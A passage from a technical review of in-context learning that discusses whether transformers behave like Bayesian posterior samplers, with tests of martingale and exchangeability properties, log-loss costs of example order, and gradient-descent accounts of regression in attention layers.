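1. Sample an environment from the prior.
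2. Collect a context, a list of up to 500 actions with their rewards, using some policy that may be poor or random.
3. Label the context with the best action for that environment, which the researchers can look up because they built it.
4. Train a transformer by log loss to predict the label from the context, and from every shorter version of it.

The trained network can work offline or online, and its weights stay fixed in both cases. Offline, it receives a finished set of observations and takes the action with the highest predicted probability. Online, it starts with an empty context, samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the action and its reward to the context, and repeats.

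Online, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, even though the network had not been trained to explore. In another experiment, the arms' payoffs followed a shared linear pattern, and the training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use the pattern. The network did much better than this algorithm, and nearly as well as one that was given the features behind the pattern, because the training labels came from the true environments, so the quality of the contexts did not limit what the network learned.

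Lee's team prove that, under idealised conditions, the network's behaviour has the same distribution as posterior sampling. For bandits, this follows from the averaging formula above. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the network as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, drawing one task from it and following that task's best policy, but Lee's theorem covers only the network's choices, not how it computes them.

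The equivalence with posterior sampling is harder to establish when an episode has several steps. In the Dark Room test, an agent has to find an invisible goal on a 10 × 10 grid. Posterior sampling draws one possible goal and heads for it throughout the episode, whereas a network that makes a fresh prediction at every step could set out for one corner and then turn towards another. For the proof, the researchers therefore also give the network the states and actions so far in the episode, so that it keeps to one draw. They left this out of the experiments, so the network is only approximately equivalent to posterior sampling there. It still did well on goals that were not in its training data, earning 61.5 points when given data from random wandering that had earned 1.1 on average.

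The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the network fits its training distribution exactly. Real networks do not, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained networks fail statistical tests for posterior sampling even when their performance is close to that of a posterior sampler. The second assumption, which Lee's team call compliance, is that the actions in the training contexts depend only on what the record shows and not on hidden knowledge of the task. The factor P(action | task) is then the same for every task and cancels when the posterior is rescaled. Treating actions as evidence therefore gives the same answer as treating them as interventions, so the method avoids the error with the boxes.

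A further experiment deliberately violated compliance by mixing an expert's choices into the training contexts. An arm that appears often in such a context is probably a good one. The resulting network made more cautious choices, which suited data from experts, but it no longer behaved like Thompson sampling. If such a network collected its own data, it could wrongly infer that an arm was good because it had often chosen that arm itself.

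Lee's team also bound the regret. For linear bandits with d features, the bound over K rounds is proportional to d√K, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles it. For multi-step problems, the bound is also multiplied by the largest ratio of a task's probability in use to its probability in training, so there is no guarantee if a task that comes up in use had zero probability in training.

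Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, drop the assumption of an exact fit. They bound the difference in total reward between the trained network and its target, which here is Thompson sampling. With rewards between −1 and 1, T rounds and n training histories, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

c × T² × √R × (√(log(N × T/δ)/n) + √ε)

Here c is a constant, N measures how many different algorithms the network could express, and ε is the network's error with the best possible weights. R compares the target's choices with those of the policy that collected the contexts, and equals 1 when they are the same. If the contexts came from random pulls of two arms and the target always chose with certainty, R would double with each round and exceed a million after 20 rounds. The bound is then far too loose to explain why networks trained on random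 contexts do well, but it suggests that collecting contexts with a policy closer to the target should reduce the training data needed.

Lin and colleagues also show that some transformer can closely approximate Thompson sampling for linear bandits, with a number of layers that grows roughly as √T. Their guarantee assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the data.

### Copying a learner instead

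Algorithm distillation uses different training targets. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the first attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action from the preceding stretch of its history. Because the learner improves over time, the transformer must continue that improvement to predict its actions accurately.

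The training data has to show the learning process. A network trained only on expert play failed to explore or learn in most of the tests, and a distilled network needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal strategy in one of the grid tasks. When Laskin and colleagues started both kinds of network with a mediocre player's history, the expert-trained one stayed at roughly that level, while the distilled one improved until it was close to optimal. Distilled networks also needed fewer attempts to learn than the original algorithms did. One way to get this speedup was to keep only every tenth episode of the training histories, so that each step in the data showed more progress.

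The network learns whatever the source algorithm does, so this method doesn't by itself make the result Bayesian. A network trained on a posterior sampler would learn posterior sampling. If the source algorithm explores poorly, the network would too, and Lin and colleagues point out that no amount of data can be expected to fix that. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer can outperform the policy that collected its data, but its training data must include the best action in each environment, or something close to it. In Lee's experiments, labels from agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked almost as well as the best actions.

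### What carries over to text

Text contains many actions, such as moves in game records, offers in negotiations and corrections to programs. A language model learns to predict these actions by minimizing log loss, so the averaging formula still applies. Its prediction for the next action is a posterior-weighted average over the people who might be acting and the situations they might be in. The text records what people did, so it doesn't label the best action.

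*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish weak players from strong ones using a chess model's internal states, and did so much better than with an untrained network's. Skill helps to predict the next move, so it becomes part of the latent task. After a series of weak moves, the best prediction is another weak move. The chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) receives both players' ratings before each game, which lets its users set the level of play. Most text has no such label and rarely states the writer's aims in full. For example, a record of a share sale may not show whether the seller expected the price to fall or needed the money.

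Training on records from players of mixed skill can even stop a model from using what it learns during a game. For example, half the players in records of a two-armed bandit might know the better arm and always pull it, while the other half toss a coin each time. A model trained on these records that chooses by sampling from its predictions might pull one arm and then the other. An informed player would never switch, so the model now predicts a coin-tosser's choices, and it will choose at random for the rest of the game, whatever rewards it receives.

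The compliance condition fails for text as well, since writers know things they don't write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its context, the model treats it as fact, as if someone who knew the answer had written it. Ortega's team argue in their 2021 paper that this effect is small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information, and can be large when they are ambiguous.

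Another problem with prompting a model for success instead of average play is that its early moves can reflect how its training players would have continued, rather than how the model itself would. Douglas's team describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners began with a diamond. A model trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more.

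Training the model further on its own games corrects this. Each time we retrain it on its own play and condition on winning again, the probability of an opening diamond rises, from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes both problems in the limit and leads to an optimal policy. Their setting is a small game with a clear reward, and they hope the result extends to language models.

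Developers can also add the missing labels after pretraining. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned pretrained language models on records labelled with an oracle's actions. In simulated problems, these models came much closer to optimal play than models that relied on the prompt alone, especially when the problems were long or only partly observable. Developers can instead train models on reward, but this favours Bayes-optimal planning only for the tasks and number of rounds used in training. If every training task ends after one action, the Bayes-optimal policy is the greedy one, and the model gets no reward for seeking information for later use.

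## The case that in-context learning breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, and the reply

Without a known prior for text, researchers can't compare a language model's predictions with an exact Bayesian answer, but they can test for properties that Bayesian predictions have under any prior. If a model lacks one of these properties, no prior can make its predictions Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by Falck, Wang and Holmes takes this approach.

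### What holds for every prior

Suppose a Bayesian believes that the examples in a prompt come independently from one latent task. The probability of the whole sequence is then

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σ P(θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ), summed over tasks θ

A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so every ordering of the examples has the same probability. Data with this property are called exchangeable. For a coin of unknown bias, the sequence heads, heads, tails has the same probability as heads, tails, heads.

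De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, the formula holds for some latent parameter θ and some prior over it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that a model that only predicts one observation after another, with no explicit prior or parameter, is still Bayesian if the sequences it generates are exchangeable. For a coin, the latent parameter is the long-run frequency of heads, so the model can draw from its posterior by generating a very long continuation and taking the fraction of heads. The spread of these fractions across continuations is the model's uncertainty about the coin.

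The martingale property follows from exchangeability. Given the tosses so far, the next toss and the hundredth toss from now must have the same probability of heads, because swapping them changes nothing:

P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ), for every k ≥ 1

So if a model generates some tosses, adds them to its prompt and predicts again, its forecast should not change on average. Laplace's rule passes this test. After the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, it gives the next toss a 4/6 probability of heads. A generated head would raise this to 5/7 and a generated tail would lower it to 4/7. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6.

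A learner that is overconfident can fail the martingale test. Suppose it squares Laplace's probabilities for heads and tails, then rescales them to add up to 1. After one head, it predicts heads with probability 0.80, where Laplace's rule gives 0.67. If it then generates a head, its forecast rises to 0.90, and if it generates a tail, the forecast falls to 0.50. Its average forecast is therefore 0.82, up from 0.80 without any new data from the coin. Falck's team call such drift "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its prediction by querying itself. This learner uses only the number of heads and tails, so the order of the tosses in its prompt doesn't affect its next prediction. Its sequences still aren't exchangeable, because it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.04 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.05.

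The martingale test can rule out exchangeability but can't establish it. For example, a learner might start by giving heads a probability of 1/2, then move that probability a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. It passes the test because its forecast never drifts on average. But it predicts heads with probability 0.505 after a tail then a head, and 0.495 after a head then a tail, so it gives recent tosses more weight than a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable would.

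Designers of transformers for exchangeable data have sometimes missed this distinction. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that several designs that ignore the order of their context do not guarantee exchangeable sequences, for the reason the overconfident learner illustrates. In their synthetic tests, such a design also did worse than an ordinary transformer.

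Falck's team use a clinical trial to explain why the property matters. A company gives 50 patients a new headache drug and 50 others ibuprofen, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, it has a language model generate results for the remaining 50 patients, repeats this many times, and uses the average outcome to decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions are exchangeable, the generated results add no information on average and reflect only the model's uncertainty. If they are not, the decision can depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, although the trial was designed so that order carries no information.

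The company also wants to know whether testing more patients would settle how well the drug works. More data would reduce its uncertainty about the drug's effect (epistemic uncertainty) but not the chance variation from one patient to the next (aleatoric uncertainty). The spread of long continuations isolates the epistemic part if the martingale property holds, but not otherwise.

### Testing models on their own continuations

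Falck's team gave three kinds of simple data to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some of the tests, GPT-4. The first was tosses of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of a 1. The second was numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1. The third was written patient records, in which a disease had a probability of 0.7 in patients with a fever and 0.3 in the others. The team stated in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution.

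For the numerical data, each model generated 200 continuations of each dataset. The researchers compared the average of the first half of the continuations with the average of the second half. They also checked whether each generated value was as closely related to the next value as to later ones, which the martingale property also requires. They then ran the same procedure on an ordinary Bayesian model and counted a language model as failing if its result fell outside the Bayesian model's 95% range.

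The researchers expected some errors, so they kept most continuations short and discarded outliers. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss will do so in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and 63% of continuations of 100.

After models saw 50 tosses, their 25-toss continuations mostly passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses failed more often. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 tosses after seeing 100, their output drifted steadily towards 1. On the normally distributed data, models often passed when the mean was 0, but every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when it was −1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

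GPT-3.5's pass on the normal data is less reassuring because the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian who believed the prompt would generate numbers with at least that variance, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it.

The remaining test measured how fast uncertainty shrinks. For a fair coin, the spread of a Bayesian's continuations roughly halves when the number of observed tosses quadruples. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5's spread was too narrow after a few tosses and too wide after many. A strong prior concentrated near 1/2 could explain the narrow early spread but not the wide later one, because the spread would have stayed narrow as the data grew.

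All these models are now several generations old, but newer ones would not necessarily pass. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only two that their developer had trained further on instructions, a stage that most current models also go through. Falck's team suggest that this training made the behaviour less Bayesian, although the two models differ from the others in other ways too. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences with random biases. It then came closer to the martingale property but still failed some checks.

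Problems with generating random values may account for part of the drift. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), language models can roughly infer a coin's bias from data but still produce skewed flips when asked to simulate the coin. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the newer model Qwen3, asked for random numbers between 1 and 100, produced only the number 42. These problems still count against the exact Bayesian account, because the generated values come from the same token probabilities that are supposed to be the posterior predictive. But a model can fail the test even when it has estimated the coin's bias correctly.

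### What a failed test refutes

The next-token probabilities of any language model multiply together into one distribution over sequences, and each prediction is a conditional probability under that distribution. Falck's team therefore go too far when they conclude that a model which fails the test is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". Failure refutes only the claim that the model combines Bayesian updating with the belief that the examples are exchangeable.

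Genewein and colleagues trained their networks on a coin that illustrates the difference, because its bias switches at unmarked moments. After a long run of heads, an exact Bayesian predictor for that coin expects heads on the next toss, but it gives heads a probability close to 1/2 on a toss a thousand steps later, because the bias will probably have changed by then. The predictor therefore fails the martingale test even though its updating is correct.

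Falck's team can answer that their prompts ruled out such switches by describing the tosses as independent draws with a fixed probability. This is a good answer for a model trained to follow instructions. But if a model was trained only on text, the weight of that description depends on the model's prior, since the writer could have made up the digits that follow. The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't treat examples as exactly exchangeable either, as Falck's team acknowledge, although its assumptions make them nearly so. The failed tests therefore count more against the simplest version of the Bayesian account than against Xie's.

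Networks can also learn from their training data whether order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times. The models' predictions hardly changed for an experiment with independent trials, in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, but they did change for an experiment in which each offer depended on the previous answer. Similarly, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on tasks from a known prior is almost insensitive to the order of its examples, although nothing in its design enforces this.

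### Later tests on ordinary questions

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and other subjects. These are closer to everyday use than coin tosses or random numbers. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, and each answer was added to the prompt for the next. Because a question had only a few possible answers, the researchers could read the probability of each one directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

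The forecasts drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim's team compare this to a warm-up period, and they note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. They reduced the drift either by adding to the prompt a few answers that the model had given independently to the same question, or by fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones. Combining the two methods worked best.

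A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. When Llama answered repeatedly with no answers in the prompt, the forecast from its long run of answers was right on only 50% of the common-sense questions. The model got 78% right when asked directly, and the repeated procedure also reached 78% when the prompt included five independent answers. Fine-tuning for coherence lowered log loss by 11% on these questions but raised it by 68% on the science questions. Kim's team conclude that coherence alone doesn't make a model calibrated. In a calibrated model, for example, answers given a probability of 70% turn out right 70% of the time.

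The same problem arises with simpler statistical models. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) shows that uncertainty estimated from generated continuations is poorly calibrated if the predictive model is even slightly wrong about the data.

Kim's prompts contain no examples with known answers, so the experiment measures how a model responds to its own forecasts rather than how it learns from evidence. The early drift in those forecasts violates the rules of Bayesian updating, which extends the objection to ordinary questions, but the results suggest that much of the violation may be temporary. The experiment can't show whether the forecasts end up close to those of a Bayesian, because nobody knows what a Bayesian would forecast for these questions.

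### The price of a violation

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but argue that it is more useful to measure how much log loss the violations cause than whether a model passes or fails. Log loss depends on the probability that a model gives to what actually comes next, not on what it would have predicted if the examples had come in another order.

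If the data come from the Bayesian's own distribution, the model's expected extra loss is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, summed over all positions. This is the result derived earlier for pretraining, which Chlon's team restate. Their theorem also covers data from another source, P. The expected difference in loss is then KL(P ‖ model) − KL(P ‖ Bayesian), which is negative if the model fits P better than the Bayesian does.

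Another result isolates the part of the loss that comes from order. Suppose we show a model the same examples in many different orders. Let q_g be its forecast for order g, and let q̄ be the average of these forecasts. The Bayesian forecast b is the same for every order. The expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen order is

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J = Σ b(y) × [log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)], summed over outcomes y

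The proof adds and subtracts log q̄(y) inside the KL divergence. J, the loss due to order, can't be negative because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For example, if the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the model gives 0.6 for half the orders and 0.4 for the rest, the averaged forecast is also 0.5, so the whole extra loss, about 0.03 bits, is due to order.

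*Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) uses a similar split for another family of networks, and calls a network "implicitly Bayesian" when the term that measures the effect of data order is zero. By de Finetti's theorem, such a network has some prior. The remaining term measures how well that prior suits the data.

Chlon's team measured these quantities on Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of open models. For binary data, their Bayesian reference adds half an imaginary observation of each symbol to the counts, whereas Laplace's rule adds a whole one. On the single prediction that followed 256 observations, the gap between model and reference was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight model. With four possible symbols, the gaps on the same prediction were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models'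 forecasts, which limits the penalty for extreme confidence.

Some errors can be large even when the average is 0.020 bits. On the binary data, the smaller model's forecast was off by about 4 percentage points on average but by 24 points in the worst case, and the larger model's worst error was almost as big. An error of 24 points is serious because, after 256 tosses, a Bayesian's estimate of a coin's bias is usually accurate to within a few points.

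The order of the observations seems to explain most of the gap. When Chlon's team averaged the forecasts over many orders, the divergence from the reference after 256 observations fell to 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 bits for the larger. These are about a tenth of the divergences for single orders, but the comparison is rough because the team computed the two sets in opposite directions.

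The gaps were larger on a harder task, in which the models saw pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line and had to predict the second digit of a new pair. The 7-billion-parameter model had a gap of 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. With two input digits instead of one, the gap was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one at 100 examples on both versions.

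The loss due to ordering also varies between real tasks. On 1,200 exam questions with eight examples in the prompt, averaging over 16 orders reduced the loss by only about 0.003 bits per question. When the models answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over passage orders reduced it by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither test has a Bayesian reference, so they measure the effect of order, not how far the models' predictions are from Bayesian ones.

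Transformers are sensitive to order because they receive positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. Chlon's team trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without these encodings. Shuffling the tosses slightly changed the predictions of the models that had them and left the others' predictions unchanged to numerical precision. The researchers then altered the encodings in the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B so that every example seemed to start at the same position. On a Bayesian prediction task, this cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 but slightly raised the loss. On a control task where the first example mattered more than the others, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 in natural-log units. The model evidently needs positional encodings because order often carries information.

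### Is the model closer to a Bayesian or to a simple count?

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with the maximum-likelihood predictor, which uses raw frequencies, because a small distance from a Bayesian predictor would mean little if a non-Bayesian rule were just as close. After a single observation of data with four possible symbols, the smaller model's forecast was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies, and the larger model's was 3.8 bits closer. The smaller model's margin fell to 0.76 bits after four observations and to 0.001 bits after 256.

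The early margins are large because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared, and at least one symbol was missing in 98% of the four-symbol prompts with four observations. The language models give unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian does. After hundreds of observations, Bayesian predictions and raw frequencies are nearly the same, so we can't tell from the figures of 0.020 and 0.011 bits which of the two a model resembles.

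The comparison is less decisive than the margins suggest. It uses forecasts averaged over many orders, while a user gets the forecast for one order. Against Laplace's rule, the margins were no more than 0.017 bits and didn't consistently favour either side. Chlon's team expected this, since Laplace's rule is itself the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior. But raw frequencies are the limit of the same family as the number of imaginary observations shrinks to zero. The test therefore shows that the models smooth their counts, and a non-Bayesian procedure that did the same would also have passed.

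### From small losses to good decisions

The failed tests and the small losses are compatible. The older models that Falck's team tested are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, and Chlon's team accept that current models aren't either. But Chlon's team also found that, on simple data, departing from exact Bayesian prediction adds little to the average log loss. That added loss may be all that matters to someone who only wants to forecast the next item.

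The company running the drug trial needs more than that, because its decision depends on the outcomes of many future patients together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters who both give the next toss of a coin a 2/3 chance of heads. One is certain that the coin's bias is 2/3. The other thinks the coin has either two heads, with probability 2/3, or two tails, with probability 1/3. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. Only the second can learn anything useful from a single toss, which would show whether the coin has two heads or two tails.

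A player in a bandit problem needs this distinction to know which arms are worth exploring. The model can provide it by generating a long series of results for each arm, and the player then picks the arm with the best series. If the model's predictions are exchangeable, this amounts to posterior sampling. Mittal and colleagues found that this forward simulation led to better choices in bandits than one-step forecasts did. But if the generated results drift, the player is no longer sampling from a posterior. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats this as a practical problem, and its method shuffles the examples and filters out generated data that look non-Bayesian.

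Log loss can be the same whether forecast errors cancel or accumulate. If the right probability of recovery is 0.5, a forecast that is 8 percentage points too high or too low adds about 0.02 bits of loss on average. Across 50 generated patients, errors in random directions would largely cancel. If every forecast were 8 points too high, the model would generate about four recoveries too many, and more if the early ones also raised its later forecasts. The long continuations that Falck's team collected drifted in one direction.

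Wen and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two measures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, choosing the action that looks best under a model's forecast instead of the exact posterior predictive loses at most √(2 × KL) in expected reward, with the KL divergence in natural-log units. For a decision about the next toss alone, the expected loss is at most 0.17 at Chlon's 0.020 bits and at most 0.12 at 0.011 bits, though the actual loss could be much smaller.

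When a decision depends on a series of outcomes, the relevant divergence is the total over all the steps. Chlon's identity uses the same total, but the figures reported for Qwen2.5 are for single predictions. The drug company has to fill in outcomes for 50 patients. If the gap stayed at 0.020 bits per patient, the bound would exceed 1 from the 37th patient on, and so guarantee nothing.

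## The case that models run a learned algorithm, not Bayes' rule

Log loss and regret depend only on a model's outputs, so we can't use them to tell how the model computes those outputs. Some researchers think an explanation of in-context learning should describe that computation. In their view, training leaves the network with a learning algorithm, perhaps a form of regression, which it runs on the examples in the prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that even ordinary least squares is an in-context learner for linear functions, since it takes a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. Unlike least squares, which statisticians designed, a network's method has to be learned through training.

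### Learning functions from examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each training prompt used a new linear function of 20 inputs, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. The network had 9.5 million weights and learned, by minimising squared error, to predict each output from the examples before it.

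Garg's team compared the network with least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and with two cruder methods, one of which averages the outputs of the nearest examples. The data had no noise, so 20 examples were enough for least squares to recover the function exactly. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The cruder methods did far worse.

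Memorisation can't explain this result. The network had seen 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but using the best match among them for a new function would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although its best match would give an error of about 0.5. (Whether a network memorises its training tasks or generalises beyond them affects which prior it effectively uses, the subject of the next section.)

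The same approach worked for other kinds of function. A transformer trained on functions in which only 3 of the 20 inputs mattered beat least squares and matched Lasso, which statisticians designed for this case. Another transformer learned decision trees from 100 examples, which two standard tree-fitting methods could not do. Garg and colleagues conclude that the networks encode learning algorithms, but similar errors are weak evidence about which ones, because any two methods close to the best possible predictor must also be close to each other.

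### One answer from several methods

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with an output of 2 and an input of 2 with an output of 3. Each output is an unknown slope w times the input, plus noise. Least squares estimates w as Σxy/Σx², which is (1 × 2 + 2 × 3)/(1 + 4) = 8/5.

A Bayesian also needs a prior for w, and here it is a normal distribution centred on zero. If the noise has variance σ² and the prior has variance τ², minus the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

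Σ(y − wx)²/(2σ²) + w²/(2τ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives Σ(y − wx)² + (σ²/τ²)w². This is exactly what ridge regression minimises, a squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The posterior is itself a normal distribution, so its peak is also its mean. Ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ² therefore returns the posterior mean for every possible set of examples:

w = Σxy/(Σx² + σ²/τ²)

If the two variances are equal, the answer here is 8/6.

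Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is ½Σ(y − wx)² and the guess is zero, one step moves w to Σxy times a chosen rate. With a rate of 1/6, the step also ends at 8/6. Someone who sees only this answer can't tell whether it came from Bayes' rule, ridge regression or a gradient step. A second prompt, with inputs 1 and 3 and outputs 2 and 5, rules out one of the three:

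| Method | Slope, first prompt | Slope, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, equal variances | 8/6 ≈ 1.33 | 17/11 ≈ 1.55 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 8/6 ≈ 1.33 | 17/11 ≈ 1.55 |
| One gradient step, rate 1/6 | 8/6 ≈ 1.33 | 17/6 ≈ 2.83 |
| Least squares | 8/5 = 1.60 | 17/10 = 1.70 |

The gradient step overshoots because its rate suited only the first pair of inputs. Ridge regression and the posterior mean are the same formula, so no prompt can separate them. The equivalence also holds for kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves and whose prediction is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that two broad ways of adapting a model to its context both amount to kernel ridge regression under squared loss, with fixed features and a linear final stage.

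### Regression inside transformers

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared trained transformers with these methods. They first proved that a transformer could run them, by giving explicit weights for one gradient step and for a ridge update on one example. They then trained transformers on linear functions, mostly with 8 inputs, and measured how far the models' predictions were from each textbook method's.

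On data without noise, their best network, which had 16 layers, closely matched least squares. With fewer than 8 examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the network's predictions followed the set with the smallest norm. Ridge regression approaches that solution as its penalty shrinks to zero, so it is also the Bayesian answer when there is no noise. The researchers then added noise and varied both its variance and the variance of the prior. In every combination, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the Bayesian value, σ²/τ², which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

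On data without noise, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with 8 or more were closest to least squares. Least squares is the Bayesian answer here, so the shallow networks were not Bayesian for their training distribution. Bayes' rule alone doesn't predict what errors a network will make when it is too small for the full calculation, but a theory of the algorithm might.

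Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, looked at the weights and showed that an attention layer can make the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. An attention layer compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each other position, its key. It then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. If the keys are the inputs of the examples and the values are their outputs, then for the first prompt above and a new input of 3, the matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 24. Multiplying by the rate of 1/6 gives a prediction of 4, the same as one gradient step (8/6 × 3). The equivalence requires linear attention, which omits the softmax, the usual operation that rescales the matches to add up to 1.

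Von Oswald's team trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression problems with 10 inputs and 10 examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of the best single step of gradient descent, and both methods got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, and a network using the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. These results are strong evidence that this network performs a step of gradient descent. It can't compute the posterior mean in general, because linear attention only multiplies and adds, while the posterior mean requires dividing by a quantity that depends on the inputs.

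The match with gradient descent was looser for larger networks. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant called GD++ that also transforms the inputs between steps. For the five-layer network, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. Networks with softmax attention, which real language models use, also matched gradient descent less closely. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, as in text, a two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to join each input to its output and its second to take a single gradient step.

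### Later revisions

Other researchers soon proposed different algorithms. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) replaces the plain gradient step with one adjusted separately for different directions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a form of gradient descent for classification, in which the model chooses between categories instead of predicting a number. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues in which transformers converged as fast as Newton's method, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, while gradient descent adds only about a fixed number.

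The evidence for the gradient-descent account is strong for small regression networks but weak for pretrained language models. Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models learn from a prompt by a kind of implicit fine-tuning, in which attention acts as gradient descent. According to Zhou's survey, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found problems with the measures and baselines behind that claim, only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and major differences in how information moves through the network. The survey also describes three objections from *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023): earlier experiments trained networks specifically to learn in context, their hand-built weights had properties that real models' weights lack, and in natural settings the order of the examples affected in-context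 learning and gradient descent differently.

### What is computed and how

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that these algorithms are compatible with it. In Marr's terms, Bayes' rule describes what a system computes, and the algorithm describes how. Ridge regression is one way to calculate a posterior mean, and gradient descent on the penalised error is another. With a learning rate of 1/10, gradient descent's successive estimates for the first prompt are 0.80, 1.12 and 1.25, which approach 8/6. Akyürek and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether predictions match from the question of what steps produce them.

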